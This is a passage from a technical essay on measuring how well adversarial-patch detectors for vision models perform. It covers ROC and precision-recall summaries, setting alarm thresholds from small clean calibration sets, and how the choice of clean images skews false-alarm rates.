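Random scoring gives an expected value of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the ten-score example, the area up to a false-alarm rate of 10% is 0.1 × 3/6, or 0.05, and the scaled value is 0.74. The scaled value depends on a single clean image, the one that scored 0.80, and would have been 0.91 if that image had scored 0.60.

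A partial AUC measures detection over the range of false-alarm rates an operator cares about, but it uses fewer clean images than the full AUC. With the false-alarm rate limited to 10%, it depends on only the seven highest clean scores out of 66, or the two highest out of 16. With a limit of 1% and 66 clean images, it gives the same information as the detection rate at zero false alarms.

Another common summary is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. The tester sets the threshold so that 95% of attacked images raise an alarm, then finds the proportion of clean images that also raise one. With many attacked images, the threshold is fairly stable, so the false-alarm rate is an ordinary proportion with a binomial interval. The detector with normal scores has a rate of 25%, with a standard error of about five percentage points for 66 clean images.

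The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is steadier than the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm limit because it depends on the middle of the clean scores rather than their extreme. However, few operators would use that threshold, because a quarter of clean images would raise an alarm. Two detectors can also have the same false-alarm rate at 95% detection but very different detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate if their ROC curves cross.

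### Distortions from pooling

Random sampling leaves the expected ROC curve unchanged, but benchmark builders don't always add images at random. Richardson and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target. The AUC stayed the same on average when they changed the number of negatives by random resampling, but rose towards 1 when they added copies of the lowest-scoring negative, which made the task easier.

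In a patch benchmark, easy attacked images have the same effect. If several patches share one set of clean images, the pooled AUC is the average of the AUCs for each patch, weighted by the number of attacked images. For example, a detector might have an AUC of 0.80 on a subtle patch. Adding nine garish patches, each with an AUC of 0.99 and as many attacked images as the subtle one, raises the pooled AUC to 0.97, although the detector is no better at finding the subtle patch.

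Sahu and colleagues' results include a real example, although their attacks are not patches. One method they tested, which measures how sharply focused each pixel is, flagged all the blurred samples as attacked. It flagged only about 12% of samples with either of the other two attacks, barely more than the 10% of clean samples it flagged. Each attack made up a third of the attacked samples, and the method's balanced accuracy was 65%. With the same detector and clean samples, balanced accuracy would have been about 90% if nine in ten attacked samples had been blurred.

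The false-alarm rate at 95% detection can fail to reflect a difficult patch. If that patch appears in 3% of the attacked images, a detector can miss it every time and still reach 95% detection overall. Separate curves for each patch avoid this, but they all use the same clean images, so one clean image with an unusual score shifts them all.

Pooling can also mix score scales. In cross-validation, the tester divides the images into groups called folds, then trains a new detector for each fold on the images outside it. Suppose one fold's detector gives clean images 0.1 and 0.2 and attacked images 0.3 and 0.4, while a second fold's detector gives clean images 0.6 and 0.7 and attacked images 0.8 and 0.9. Each detector has an AUC of 1. Merging the eight scores into one curve gives an AUC of 0.75, because the clean images in the second fold score higher than the attacked images in the first.

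Merging can also inflate the AUC, for example when the fold with the higher scores has more than its share of attacked images. Averaging the folds' AUCs prevents both errors. This helps little at strict thresholds, because splitting 66 clean images into five folds leaves only 13 or 14 in each, so the lowest false-alarm rate above zero is at least 7%. Merging scores from Kumar and Agarwal's detectors, which they trained separately on each of ten patches, would cause the same problem of scale.

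### How SpaNN's comparison was plotted

SpaNN, NAPGuard and ObjectSeeker give each image a detection score, so Byrd Victorica and colleagues could draw ROC curves directly from the scores. Themis and Jedi normally return only a decision, so the team varied each method's internal settings and measured the true-positive and false-positive rates again to get several points for each curve.

For Themis, two thresholds each ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, giving 361 combinations. The plot shows only the Pareto-optimal ones, meaning those that no other combination beat on one rate without losing on the other. For Jedi, one threshold was reduced to a half, a quarter and an eighth of its original value.

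Choosing the best settings on the test images makes a method look better than it is, because some settings will do well by luck. With 66 clean images, a setting with a true false-alarm rate of 3% has a 13% chance of raising no false alarms. The Pareto filter tends to keep these lucky settings and discard unlucky ones that are just as good. The plotted points for Themis therefore probably lie above and to the left of where the same settings would fall on new images.

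The accuracy table has a similar problem, because Byrd Victorica and colleagues report each detector at its "best-performing setting" and describe no separate data for choosing it. If ten settings each had a true accuracy of 85% and made independent errors, the highest accuracy measured on 132 test images would average nearly 90%. The real gain is smaller because settings of the same detector make many of the same errors, but SpaNN leads Themis by only 2.3 percentage points on effective single-patch attacks.

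This selection probably doesn't favour SpaNN over Themis, since the team had more settings to choose from for Themis. Jedi had far fewer, so a fuller search might have improved its result. On ImageNet, with tens of thousands of test images, luck would add only a small fraction of a percentage point. Choosing each setting on separate data would remove the bias on both datasets.

A few measured points also leave most of a ROC curve unknown. A straight line between two points shows the rates an operator would get by choosing at random between the two settings for each image, not the rates at an untested setting between them. Saito and Rehmsmeier give the related example of the convex hull, which bridges the dips in a ROC curve and so always has at least as large an area. An AUC calculated by joining Jedi's points to the corners of the plot would mostly measure the area under those connecting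 lines.

In the extreme case, an ROC curve has only one measured point, and joining it to the corners (0,0) and (1,1) gives an area equal to the balanced accuracy. Sahu and colleagues list 20 AUCs, four for each of five methods, treating each type of image in turn as the positive class. All 20 are within 0.004 of the balanced accuracy implied by the detection and false-positive rates printed beside them, so Sahu and colleagues probably calculated the AUCs from final decisions instead of scores. The figures are valid as balanced accuracies, but they contain no information about performance at other thresholds.

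### ROC or precision-recall

The precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate as the threshold moves, and average precision summarises the area under it. Researchers disagree about whether this curve is better than the ROC curve for imbalanced data. Most of the argument concerns data with rare positives, such as a few disease genes among thousands of harmless ones. In patch benchmarks, however, the positives are attacked images, and the negatives, which are clean images, are rare.

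Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision-recall curves. In their simulation, a classifier finds 500 of 1,000 positives at a false-positive rate of 16%. With 1,000 negatives, it raises 160 false alarms, and about three-quarters of its alarms are correct. With 10,000 negatives, it raises 1,600 false alarms, and only about a quarter of its alarms are correct. The ROC curve is the same in both cases, so a viewer could easily overlook how poor the classifier would be in the second.

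They also found that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. They tested programs that search for a certain kind of gene on a dataset with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had a higher AUC than MiRFinder (0.886 against 0.772), but MiRFinder had a larger area under the precision-recall curve (0.106 against 0.054).

Richardson and colleagues also found in simulations that ROC curves stay the same when the class ratio changes, but they consider this an advantage because the curve describes the classifier rather than the mix of items in one dataset. They note that a user can still work out precision from the true-positive and false-positive rates. Saito and Rehmsmeier also showed that two classifiers can both have an AUC of 0.8 even though one is much better among the highest scores. Richardson and colleagues agree that the full AUC hides this difference but show that a partial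 AUC reveals it at every class ratio.

McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve should depend on which mistakes matter, not on class imbalance. They prove that swapping a negative item with a positive item ranked just below it always raises the AUC by the same amount, but raises the area under the precision-recall curve more when the two items have high scores. In the ten-score example, swapping the scores 0.80 and 0.74 raises the AUC by 0.042 and average precision by 0.033. Swapping 0.52 and 0.35 also raises the AUC by 0.042, but raises average precision by only 0.018.

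McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that this emphasis on high scores suits users for whom false alarms are a serious problem, but warn that it can also favour groups in which positives are more common. In one experiment, they simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%. Selecting models by the area under the precision-recall curve improved the ranking mainly in the 5% group, and in one version of the experiment made it worse in the 1% group. A patch benchmark could have the same problem if, say, street scenes contained patches more often than indoor ones.

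Saito and Rehmsmeier's advice to use precision-recall curves for imbalanced data backfires when clean images are the rare group. With 10,000 attacked and 1,000 clean images, their example classifier would have a precision of 97% despite its 16% false-alarm rate. They are right to be concerned about precision in actual use, but a precision-recall curve from such a benchmark does not measure it.

Treating clean images as the positive class would make the positives rare again, as in the biological examples. But average precision would then depend most on the lowest-scoring images, which look cleanest to the detector. In the ten-score example, correcting the lower pair would raise it by 0.063, compared with 0.024 for the higher pair. A detector would improve on this measure mainly by giving fewer attacked images very low scores, but false alarms at a strict threshold come from clean images with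 very high scores.

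## Setting the alarm threshold with few clean images

An operator has to set a single alarm threshold and can do so using only clean scores. The operator scores the calibration images, chooses a rank k, and sets the threshold at the k-th highest score. A new image raises an alarm if its score is higher than the threshold.

The true false-alarm rate at this threshold depends on which clean images happened to be in the calibration set. To see how much it varies, give each calibration image a number u, the share of all clean images that would score higher than it. If the scores are independent and continuous, so that no two are equal, the n values of u fall evenly at random between 0 and 1. The false-alarm rate at the k-th highest score is the k-th smallest u. The n values cut the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps with the same average width, so the rate averages k/(n + 1). Its full distribution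 is

false-alarm rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k),

whatever the detector. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, credit this result to earlier work and point out that the relative spread of the rate shrinks roughly with the square root of n times the target rate.

For a target of 5%, the operator sets the threshold at the kth-highest of the n calibration scores, where k is the largest whole number for which k/(n + 1) is at most 5%. With 66 calibration images, the threshold is the third-highest score. The true false-alarm rate then averages 4.5%, but it ranges from 0.9% to 10.5% across the middle 95% of calibration sets. With 800 images, the threshold is the 40th-highest score, the average is 5.0%, and the range is 3.6% to 6.6%. Frames from the same video clip are not fully independent, so a calibration set made of them gives a wider range than its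 size suggests.

### On average or with high probability

A threshold rule can meet its target false-alarm rate on average and still exceed it in many calibration sets. With 66 images and the threshold at the third-highest score, the true rate exceeds 5% in 35% of calibration sets. With 800 images and the threshold at the 40th-highest score, it exceeds 5% in 48%. The extra images make large overshoots rare, but overshoots are more frequent overall because the average rate is now almost exactly 5%.

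Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated the problem by simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each, with about half the items from the class whose false alarms they wanted to limit. In each dataset they chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true rate below 5%. Choosing the threshold by five-fold cross-validation did no better.

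Their remedy is named after the Neyman-Pearson approach to hypothesis testing, which limits one kind of error and then minimises the other. The user sets a false-alarm limit, a, and a permitted chance, d, of exceeding it. The detector trains on the attacked images and a random half of the clean images. It then scores the remaining clean images, and the user sets the threshold at the lowest of these scores that keeps the chance of exceeding the limit at or below d.

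To calculate that chance, consider the clean images that score highest, up to a share a of all clean images. The true rate exceeds a only if fewer than k of the n calibration images come from this top group. Each has a chance a of doing so, which gives

P(rate > a) = Σ C(n, j) aʲ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n. If some scores are tied, the true chance is at most this value.

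The strictest threshold that the calibration scores offer is the highest one, with k = 1. The sum then has a single term, (1 − a)ⁿ, the chance that no calibration image comes from the top group. This has to be at most d, so the calibration set needs

n ≥ log d / log(1 − a).

At d = 0.05, the minimum is 59 clean images for a false-alarm limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Bounding the false-alarm rate after a test with no false alarms takes the same numbers of clean images, because both calculations use (1 − a)ⁿ.

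With the 16 clean images of GAP's hardest level, even a threshold at the highest score would have a 44% chance of exceeding a 5% limit. Tong and colleagues advise users with too few images to relax either the limit or the permitted chance. A limit of 10% at d = 0.05 requires 29 images, and a limit of 5% at d = 0.1 requires 45. (Their discussion swaps these two figures.)

The table compares the two rules for a target of 5%. "High probability" means d = 0.05.

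| Clean images | Rule | Threshold at | Average true rate | Middle 95% of rates | Chance of exceeding 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | On average | 3rd-highest score | 4.5% | 0.9% to 10.5% | 35% |
| 66 | High probability | Highest score | 1.5% | 0.04% to 5.4% | 3% |
| 800 | On average | 40th-highest score | 5.0% | 3.6% to 6.6% | 48% |
| 800 | High probability | 30th-highest score | 3.7% | 2.5% to 5.2% | 4% |

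The stronger guarantee leads to more missed patches, especially when there are few clean images. The detector with normally distributed scores from the ROC example catches about 75% of attacked images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches about 71% at 3.7%, the average rate for the high-probability rule with 800 clean images, and about 56% at 1.5%, the average with 66 clean images.

Whether the stronger promise is worth this depends on who relies on it. A company that calibrates a separate detector for each of a thousand shops can accept false-alarm rates above 5% in some shops and below 5% in others. A carmaker that calibrates one detector and installs it in every car has no such spread, so if that detector's rate is above 5%, the whole fleet is affected.

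### Conformal outlier tests

Conformal anomaly detection reaches the same threshold by a different route. It converts the score of each new image into a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

The detector raises an alarm if p is at most the target rate. With 66 calibration images and a target of 5%, it does so when at most two calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, which again puts the threshold at the third-highest score. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents a free package that does this for any detector that returns a score, including one someone else has already trained.

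The standard conformal guarantee is the weaker of the two because it holds only on average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues describe a company that buys one expensive clean dataset and wants to know how its own system will behave. An average over other companies' datasets is of little use to it. By the Beta formula, with a target false-alarm rate of 10% and 100 calibration images, the true rate exceeds 15% for about one calibration set in 18. With a target of 1% and 1,600 images, the true rate still exceeds 1.5% for about 3% of calibration sets.

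Bates and colleagues therefore adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen probability, they are valid at every threshold at once. This suits an operator who may want to move the threshold later, because Tong and colleagues' rule covers only one false-alarm limit, fixed in advance. The adjusted p-values are also stricter. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% permitted chance of failure, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. That minimum is about twice the false-alarm limit that a single threshold at the highest calibration score could support.

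Every later image is compared with the same calibration set, so an unluckily low threshold raises the false-alarm rate for all of them. This matters when an operator pools evidence from many frames, because Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that in large samples with three new images per calibration image, a Fisher test set to a 5% chance of a false alarm for the whole batch actually has a 20.5% chance.

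Conformal p-values can also limit the share of alarms that are false, which is one minus precision. This is usually done with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of a batch of m images, finds the largest rank j whose p-value is at most j/m times the chosen share, and flags every image up to that rank. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure works with conformal p-values, on average over calibration sets. However, it requires very small p-values when attacks are rare, and a conformal p-value cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1). Flagging a single image in a batch of 1,000 while limiting false alarms to 10% of all alarms requires a p-value of at most 0.0001, and therefore at least 9,999 clean calibration images.

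Attacked images in the calibration set usually push the threshold up. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that such contamination often lowers the false-alarm rate well below its target and makes the detector miss more outliers. Suppose 40 of 800 calibration images contain an unnoticed patch and all 40 score above every clean image. For a target false-alarm rate of 2%, the threshold is the 16th-highest score, which belongs to an attacked image. The detector would raise no false alarms, but it would catch only about 39% of similar attacks.

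### Why the threshold needs other images for its test

When the threshold is the third-highest of 66 clean scores, two of those images score above it, assuming no ties. A tester who reuses the 66 images will therefore report a false-alarm rate of 2/66, or 3.0%, for any detector, while the true rate averages 4.5%. With the threshold at the highest score, the reported rate is always zero and the true rate averages 1.5%. The bias is small with 800 images, where the reported rate is 4.9% and the true rate averages 5.0%. Even then, the tester learns nothing about the detector from the reported rate, because it depends only on the chosen rank and the number of images.

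The Beta distribution gives a valid upper bound on the false-alarm rate without a test on separate clean images. If the threshold is the third-highest of 66 calibration scores, the true rate is below 9.2% with 95% probability. This prediction holds only if the calibration images are independent, resemble the images the detector will be used on, and played no part in its training. Testing on separate clean images can reveal that one of these assumptions is wrong. The prediction also fails if the developer picks the threshold that gives the best accuracy on the test set, for the same reason that picking the best point on a ROC curve overstates a detector's performance.

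The procedure worked in an older study of a different kind of attack, where clean images were plentiful. In *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, Kumar (2018; not the Kumar of the patch benchmark) looked for faint changes spread over a whole picture. He calculated one number for each clean training image and declared a new image attacked if its number fell below the 5th or above the 95th percentile, for a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The measured rate was about 10% on the separate test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each dataset had at least 50,000 clean images for setting the limits and 10,000 for testing them, so chance could have moved either figure by only a fraction of a percentage point.

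### Splitting or cross-fitting

Dividing 66 clean images equally leaves 33 for setting the threshold and 33 for testing it. The high-probability rule at 5% needs 59 images, so the threshold can no longer satisfy it. If the operator controls only the average false-alarm rate and sets the threshold at the highest of the 33 scores, the true rate averages 2.9%, with a 95% range from 0.1% to 10.6%. If the test on the other 33 images then produced no false alarms, it would show only that the rate is probably below 8.7%.

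A set of 800 clean images is large enough to split in half. Applying the high-probability rule to 400 images gives a threshold with an average false-alarm rate of 3.2%, compared with 3.7% when the rule uses all 800, so the detector catches slightly fewer patches. The other 400 images are then used to measure the false-alarm rate, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points.

Cross-fitting uses every image both to set a threshold and to test one. The tester divides the clean images into folds and tests each fold at a threshold set on the others. This avoids the bias of testing a threshold on the images used to set it, but does little to test a finished detector. With 66 images and one image per fold, each threshold is the third-highest score among the other 65. An image exceeds its threshold only if it is among the top three of the 66, so there are always three false alarms, a rate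 of 4.5%. That is the correct average for thresholds set this way on 65 images, but the tester could calculate it without any images. Larger folds let the count vary a little, but the result is still an average over several thresholds, not the rate at the threshold the operator will use.

Cross-fitting is more useful when the same clean images also have to train the detector. Some detectors train only on clean images, including a version of SpaNN that Byrd Victorica and colleagues report performs remarkably well. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, train one detector per fold on the images outside that fold, so each image is scored by a detector that was not trained on it. They then use all the scores for calibration. The table shows how this would work with 100 clean images.

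| Method | Clean images to train each detector | Calibration scores | Smallest possible p-value | Detectors to train | Guarantee on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 2.0% | 1 | Exact |
| Ten folds | 90 | 100 | 1.0% | 10 | Approximate |
| One image per fold | 99 | 100 | 1.0% | 100 | Approximate |

The guarantee becomes approximate because the detectors share training images, which breaks the symmetry between calibration images and new ones. Hennhöfer and Preisach call the resulting p-values heuristic approximations. Different detectors may also score on different scales. The more careful "plus" versions compare the new image with each calibration image using scores from the same detector. The operator must then keep all ten or 100 detectors and run them on every new image, which may be too slow for a camera. None of the three methods leaves any clean images for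 a final test.

As a compromise, Tong and colleagues repeat the random split several times and let the resulting detectors vote. In their experiments this kept the false-alarm rate under control and reduced missed detections, but their proof covers only a single split. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers*, avoid splitting by assuming that the data fit a linear discriminant model, in which features are normally distributed. With few clean images, a tester would struggle to check that assumption in the upper tail, where the threshold lies.

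For patch detection, it is often best to train the detector on a large public collection, so that all the scarce clean images from the intended setting can be used to set and test the threshold. The minimum of 59 or 299 applies only to images held out for the threshold, so training the detector on other data does not raise it.

### Training on ten attacked images per clean one

Adding attacked images to the training set can produce a detector that raises more false alarms, so a high false-alarm rate measured after such training may be accurate. Adding them to the test set does not change a finished detector.

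The effect is easiest to see in a calibrated classifier, one whose output can be read as the probability that an image is attacked, given the mix it was trained on. By Bayes' rule, its log-odds for an image x are

log [P(attacked | x) / P(clean | x)] = log [P(x | attacked) / P(x | clean)] + log [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the share of training images that are attacked. In balanced training the last term is zero. With ten attacked images per clean one it is log 10, or 2.3, for every image. A classifier with a fixed threshold of 0.5 then raises an alarm even when the image's features are up to ten times as common among clean images as among attacked ones.

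In the example with normal scores, a calibrated classifier trained on a balanced set has a false-alarm rate of 12% and a detection rate of 88% at a threshold of 0.5. Training on ten attacked images per clean one raises the false-alarm rate to 43% and the detection rate to 98%.

To correct the output, subtract the log-odds of an attack in training and add the log-odds in use:

corrected log-odds = log-odds − log [π_train / (1 − π_train)] + log [π_use / (1 − π_use)].

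An output of 0.90 from the imbalanced classifier means odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by ten gives odds of 0.9 to 1, or a probability of 0.47 on a balanced mix, just below the threshold of 0.5. If only one image in 1,000 is attacked in use, even an output of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of about 1% that the image is attacked. An operator can get the balanced classifier's decisions without changing the outputs by raising the threshold to 10/11, or about 0.91.

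The correction shifts every image's log-odds by the same amount, so it doesn't change the order of the scores or the ROC curve. An operator who sets the threshold at the k-th highest clean score therefore doesn't need it. The correction also can't make up for a lack of variety in the clean training images. A small set may include no hedges or posters, and shifting all the scores equally won't help the detector distinguish these from adversarial patches.

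Kumar and Agarwal trained each detector on a single patch, with equal numbers of clean and patched images, so the log 10 shift shouldn't arise. It would arise in a logistic regression trained on all ten patches at once, because each collection in their dataset has 12,000 patched training images and 1,200 clean ones. Their best detector for unfamiliar patches uses scikit-learn's SGD classifier with default settings, whose output is not a probability, so the correction formula would be at best a rough guide for it. Setting the threshold from held-out clean scores would work for both classifiers.

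### Changing the ratio at test time

An older paper, *DAD++* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2023), varied the ratio of clean to attacked images in its tests, though it studied faint perturbations of whole images rather than patches. Its defence trains a detector on an unrelated image collection, then adapts it to the unlabelled mix of clean and attacked images it has to judge. The paper tested this defence with two attacked images per clean one and with two clean images per attacked one, using the PGD and Auto-Attack attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs.

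The table shows their detector's false-alarm rates, calculated from its accuracy on clean images, with detection rates in brackets. The middle column comes from their main experiment, which pairs the test images with attacked copies.

| Collection and attack | 1 clean to 2 attacked | About 1 to 1 | 2 clean to 1 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.3% (86.9%) | 8.4% (91.3%) | 7.9% (93.3%) |
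| CIFAR-10, Auto-Attack | 1.0% (90.4%) | 1.8% (83.5%) | 6.7% (91.9%) |
| CUB, PGD | 7.3% (86.2%) | 16.0% (94.1%) | 3.0% (84.4%) |
| CUB, Auto-Attack | 3.8% (70.8%) | 10.2% (74.2%) | 22.9% (79.2%) |

Nayak and colleagues conclude that the detector is more accurate when attacked images outnumber clean ones. That holds for balanced accuracy in three of the four rows, all except CUB with PGD. In those three rows, the false-alarm rate is much higher when most images are clean.

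A detector fixed before testing would show this pattern only by chance, but this one adapts to the test set. During adaptation, the diversity loss in the training objective pushes the detector's average prediction towards an even split between clean and attacked. If two-thirds of the images are clean, the detector can get closer to that split by labelling some of them as attacked, and if two-thirds are attacked, it can do so by labelling some of those as clean. This probably explains the three rows, although Nayak and colleagues did not test it by removing the diversity loss, and the CUB result for PGD goes the other way.

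The direction is also the opposite of the log 10 shift, in which more attacked training images lead to more false alarms. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how a patch detector with ordinary supervised training would respond to an imbalanced benchmark. To test that, researchers would need to train the same detector at several ratios of attacked to clean images, using the same clean images each time. They would then compare false-alarm rates on one separate clean set, both at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and at a threshold set from calibration scores.

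## Which images count as clean

Confidence intervals and calibrated thresholds depend on the clean images being a random sample of the pictures the detector will receive in use. Suppose a shop tests a detector on 1,000 photographs from the camera above one aisle and gets 30 false alarms. The Wilson interval runs from 2.1% to 4.3%. The shop then installs the detector above another aisle, where posters cover the wall and the true rate is 9%. Testing on 100,000 photographs from the first aisle would have narrowed the interval to between 2.9% and 3.1%, which still excludes the second aisle's rate.

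The gap of six percentage points between the aisles is bias, and it adds to the random error:

typical error = √( bias² + SE² ).

The estimate from the 1,000 photographs from the wrong aisle has a standard error of 0.5 points, but bias raises its typical error to 6.0 points. Fifty random photographs from the right aisle give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 4.0 points, which is better despite its much wider interval.

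### Objects, faces and scenery

False-alarm rates can differ greatly between image collections, as they do for an older patch detector, *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023). Jujutsu looks for the region of an image that most influences a classifier. It computes a saliency map, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the classifier's output, then smooths the map and draws a box around its peak, covering about 20% of the image. It copies the boxed region into the least influential part of two other photographs and raises an alarm if the classifier gives both of them the label it gave the original image. A patch designed to work in any scene will still make the classifier give that label, which a piece of ordinary scenery usually won't do.

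A second stage checks each alarm by masking the suspicious region and filling it with generated image content. It withdraws the alarm if the label stays the same. The table shows the false-alarm rates before this check and after it, with the whole region masked.

| Collection | Content | False-alarm rate | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Objects in 1,000 classes | 3.8% to 4.2% | 1.7% |
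| ImageNette | Objects in ten of those classes | 8.1% to 9.2% | 0.9% |
| Place365 | Indoor and outdoor scenes | 0.5% to 0.6% | 0.2% |
| CelebA | Faces | 0% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues used 10,000 photographs each from ImageNet and Places365, so random error explains at most a few tenths of a percentage point of the gap between the two false-alarm rates. They attribute the higher rates on object photographs to the box, which may contain an entire object, such as a small bird. The classifier then recognises the bird in the other two photographs. In a face or a landscape, the box contains only a fragment. The explanation is plausible, and they also note that a larger box can raise the false-alarm rate.

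ImageNette is drawn from ImageNet but has twice its false-alarm rate. The guarded classifier is probably part of the reason, because on ImageNette it chooses among ten labels instead of 1,000, so unrelated pictures are more likely to get the same label. Object size does not obviously explain the difference.

The average first-stage rate over the four collections is 3.3%, but the standard deviation between them is about four points, so the average would be a poor forecast for a fifth collection, even if it were based on many more photographs. The second stage also changes which pictures cause false alarms, since ImageNette has a lower rate than ImageNet after it. A set of clean images chosen because they are difficult for one version of a detector may therefore be easy for the next.

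### Crowded backgrounds and half-hidden people

Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, detect attacks on object detectors by adding patches of their own. One kind, the "canary", shows an object such as a zebra that the object detector should find easily in a clean image but miss near an adversarial patch. The defence raises an alarm if the detector misses that object. The other kind, the "woodpecker", counteracts an adversarial patch, and the defence raises an alarm if the detector then finds a person it had missed before.

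On 6,071 clean images, canaries caused false alarms on 4.9%, woodpeckers on 1.4%, and the two together on 5.5%. Canaries caused false alarms in front of complex backgrounds, where the object detector missed the zebra. Woodpeckers sometimes made the detector mistake content near the edge of the image for a person hidden by a patch.

The defence adds its patches only next to faint boxes, places where the object detector has some evidence of a person but too little to report one. A blurred or partly visible person can produce such a box. Images without a faint box automatically pass as clean. Feng and colleagues found faint boxes around unattacked objects in 15.5% of their images, so all the false alarms must come from roughly that share. Canaries raise a false alarm on about one in three of those images. If half of a camera's frames contained faint boxes and that rate held, canaries would raise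 false alarms on about 16% of all frames.

Feng and colleagues also tested other defences on their clean images, which came from VOC2007, COCO, INRIA-Person and the team's own photography. DetectorGuard raised false alarms on 15.5% of these images, about ten times the 1.4% to 1.7% that Xiang and Mittal measured on KITTI's street scenes. Differences in what the images show may explain much of the gap, but the two teams also protected different object detectors.

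The 15.5% figure is itself doubtful. Feng and colleagues give DetectorGuard a false-alarm rate of 37.3% on the 2,855 clean images that they pair with unfamiliar attacks. That is about 1,065 false alarms, more than the 941 that a rate of 15.5% would produce on all 6,071 images. Feng and colleagues also break the rates down by attack, although clean images contain no attack. A breakdown by image collection would have shown how much the rate depends on the images.

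In another experiment, they trained the defensive patches separately for individual scenes, using 20 photographs from each. Precision was 100% in every test, which means there were no false alarms. They suggest this training for fixed surveillance cameras. It would be less useful for a car, whose surroundings keep changing.

### Posters, logos and QR codes

Some clean images are hard because they contain harmless objects that a detector can mistake for patches. Likely examples are posters, logos, printed clothing, QR codes and stickers. Many detectors search for compact areas with strong contrast, dense detail or sharp edges, and printed designs often have all of these. Attackers also imitate such designs. Kumar and Agarwal cite work on adversarial patches disguised as QR codes to make them less suspicious. Training a detector to catch those patches could easily cause more false alarms on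 real QR codes.

Hard images can dominate the overall false-alarm rate even when they are rare. Suppose they make up 1% of a camera's clean images, and a detector raises false alarms on 60% of them and on 0.2% of the rest. The overall rate is

0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 0.2% = 0.8%.

The hard images cause three-quarters of the false alarms. If they made up 2% of the images, the overall false-alarm rate would rise to 1.4% without any change in the detector.

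If 1% of clean images are hard, a random sample of n clean images contains no hard ones with probability 0.99ⁿ. That probability is 85% for 16 images (the number in GAP's hardest level), 52% for 66 and 6% for 288. A sample of 800 will contain about eight hard images, too few to measure the detector's false-alarm rate on them precisely. If five of the eight raise an alarm, the Clopper-Pearson interval for that rate runs from 24% to 91%.

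Missing the hard images by chance is a random error, which a valid confidence interval accounts for. If a detector raises no false alarms on 66 images, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 4.4%, well above the true 0.8%. The interval does not account for a collection that excludes hard images. If the detector raises 20 false alarms on 10,000 easy photographs, the Wilson interval runs from 0.13% to 0.31%, so a tester would conclude with great confidence that the rate is less than half its true value.

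A tester can instead collect hard images deliberately and weight each group's false-alarm rate by the group's share of images in use. With 100 hard and 700 ordinary images, the standard error of the overall rate would be about 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for 800 random images. Pooling the 800 images without weights would inflate the false-alarm rate to about 7.7%. The tester also needs a reasonable estimate of the share of hard images in use, which may require looking through many frames. This takes much less work than labelling objects in them, and the detector doesn't have to process them.

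No single list of hard images will suit every detector. A small bird in the middle of a plain sky is likely to trigger a false alarm in Jujutsu's first stage but should cause no trouble for a canary-based detector, which fails against cluttered backgrounds. Testers can find some hard images by running the detector on a large clean collection and looking at the highest scores. They then need new images of the same kinds for the test, since the ones they found were selected as the worst cases.

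### Noise without a patch

Kumar and Agarwal's dataset contains 4,800 photographs with added noise but no patch. The dataset table lists them under "Attack" with the patched images, but the description of the experiments puts noisy images without a patch in the clean class, as does the definition used here.

The choice of label matters a great deal. The invented detector raises alarms on 7,600 of 8,000 patched images and 24 of 800 ordinary clean ones. The table below adds 2,400 noisy images without a patch, the number in each of Kumar and Agarwal's two collections.

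| Alarms on the 2,400 noisy images | False-alarm rate, noisy images clean | Detection rate, noisy images clean | False-alarm rate, noisy images attacked | Detection rate, noisy images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 95.0% | 3.0% | 73.1% |
| 240 | 8.3% | 95.0% | 3.0% | 75.4% |
| 2,400 | 75.8% | 95.0% | 3.0% | 96.2% |

The detector that ignores noise ranks best if noisy images count as clean, but the one that raises an alarm on every noisy image ranks best if they count as attacked. Under the second labeling, a detector that correctly finds no patch in these images is scored as missing more than a quarter of attacks.

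A noisy image without a patch can reasonably be labelled clean or not clean, depending on the alarm's purpose. Kumar and Agarwal treat noise and patches as two threats to a vision model. A system meant to reject any unreliable image has reason to reject a very noisy one. But if the alarm sends someone to look for a sticker, an alarm on a grainy night-time photograph without one is false. The description of their experiments fits this second purpose, since they want patch detectors to keep working when noise is present.

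Even with the label settled, a pooled rate can mislead because it depends on the mix of images. The 8.3% in the middle row combines 3% on ordinary photographs with 10% on noisy ones, and the noisy images get three times the weight only because there are three kinds of noise. A camera that works mainly in daylight would have a rate closer to 3%. The noise is also artificial, so the 10% might not hold for real camera grain in poor light.

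### Wrongly marked regions

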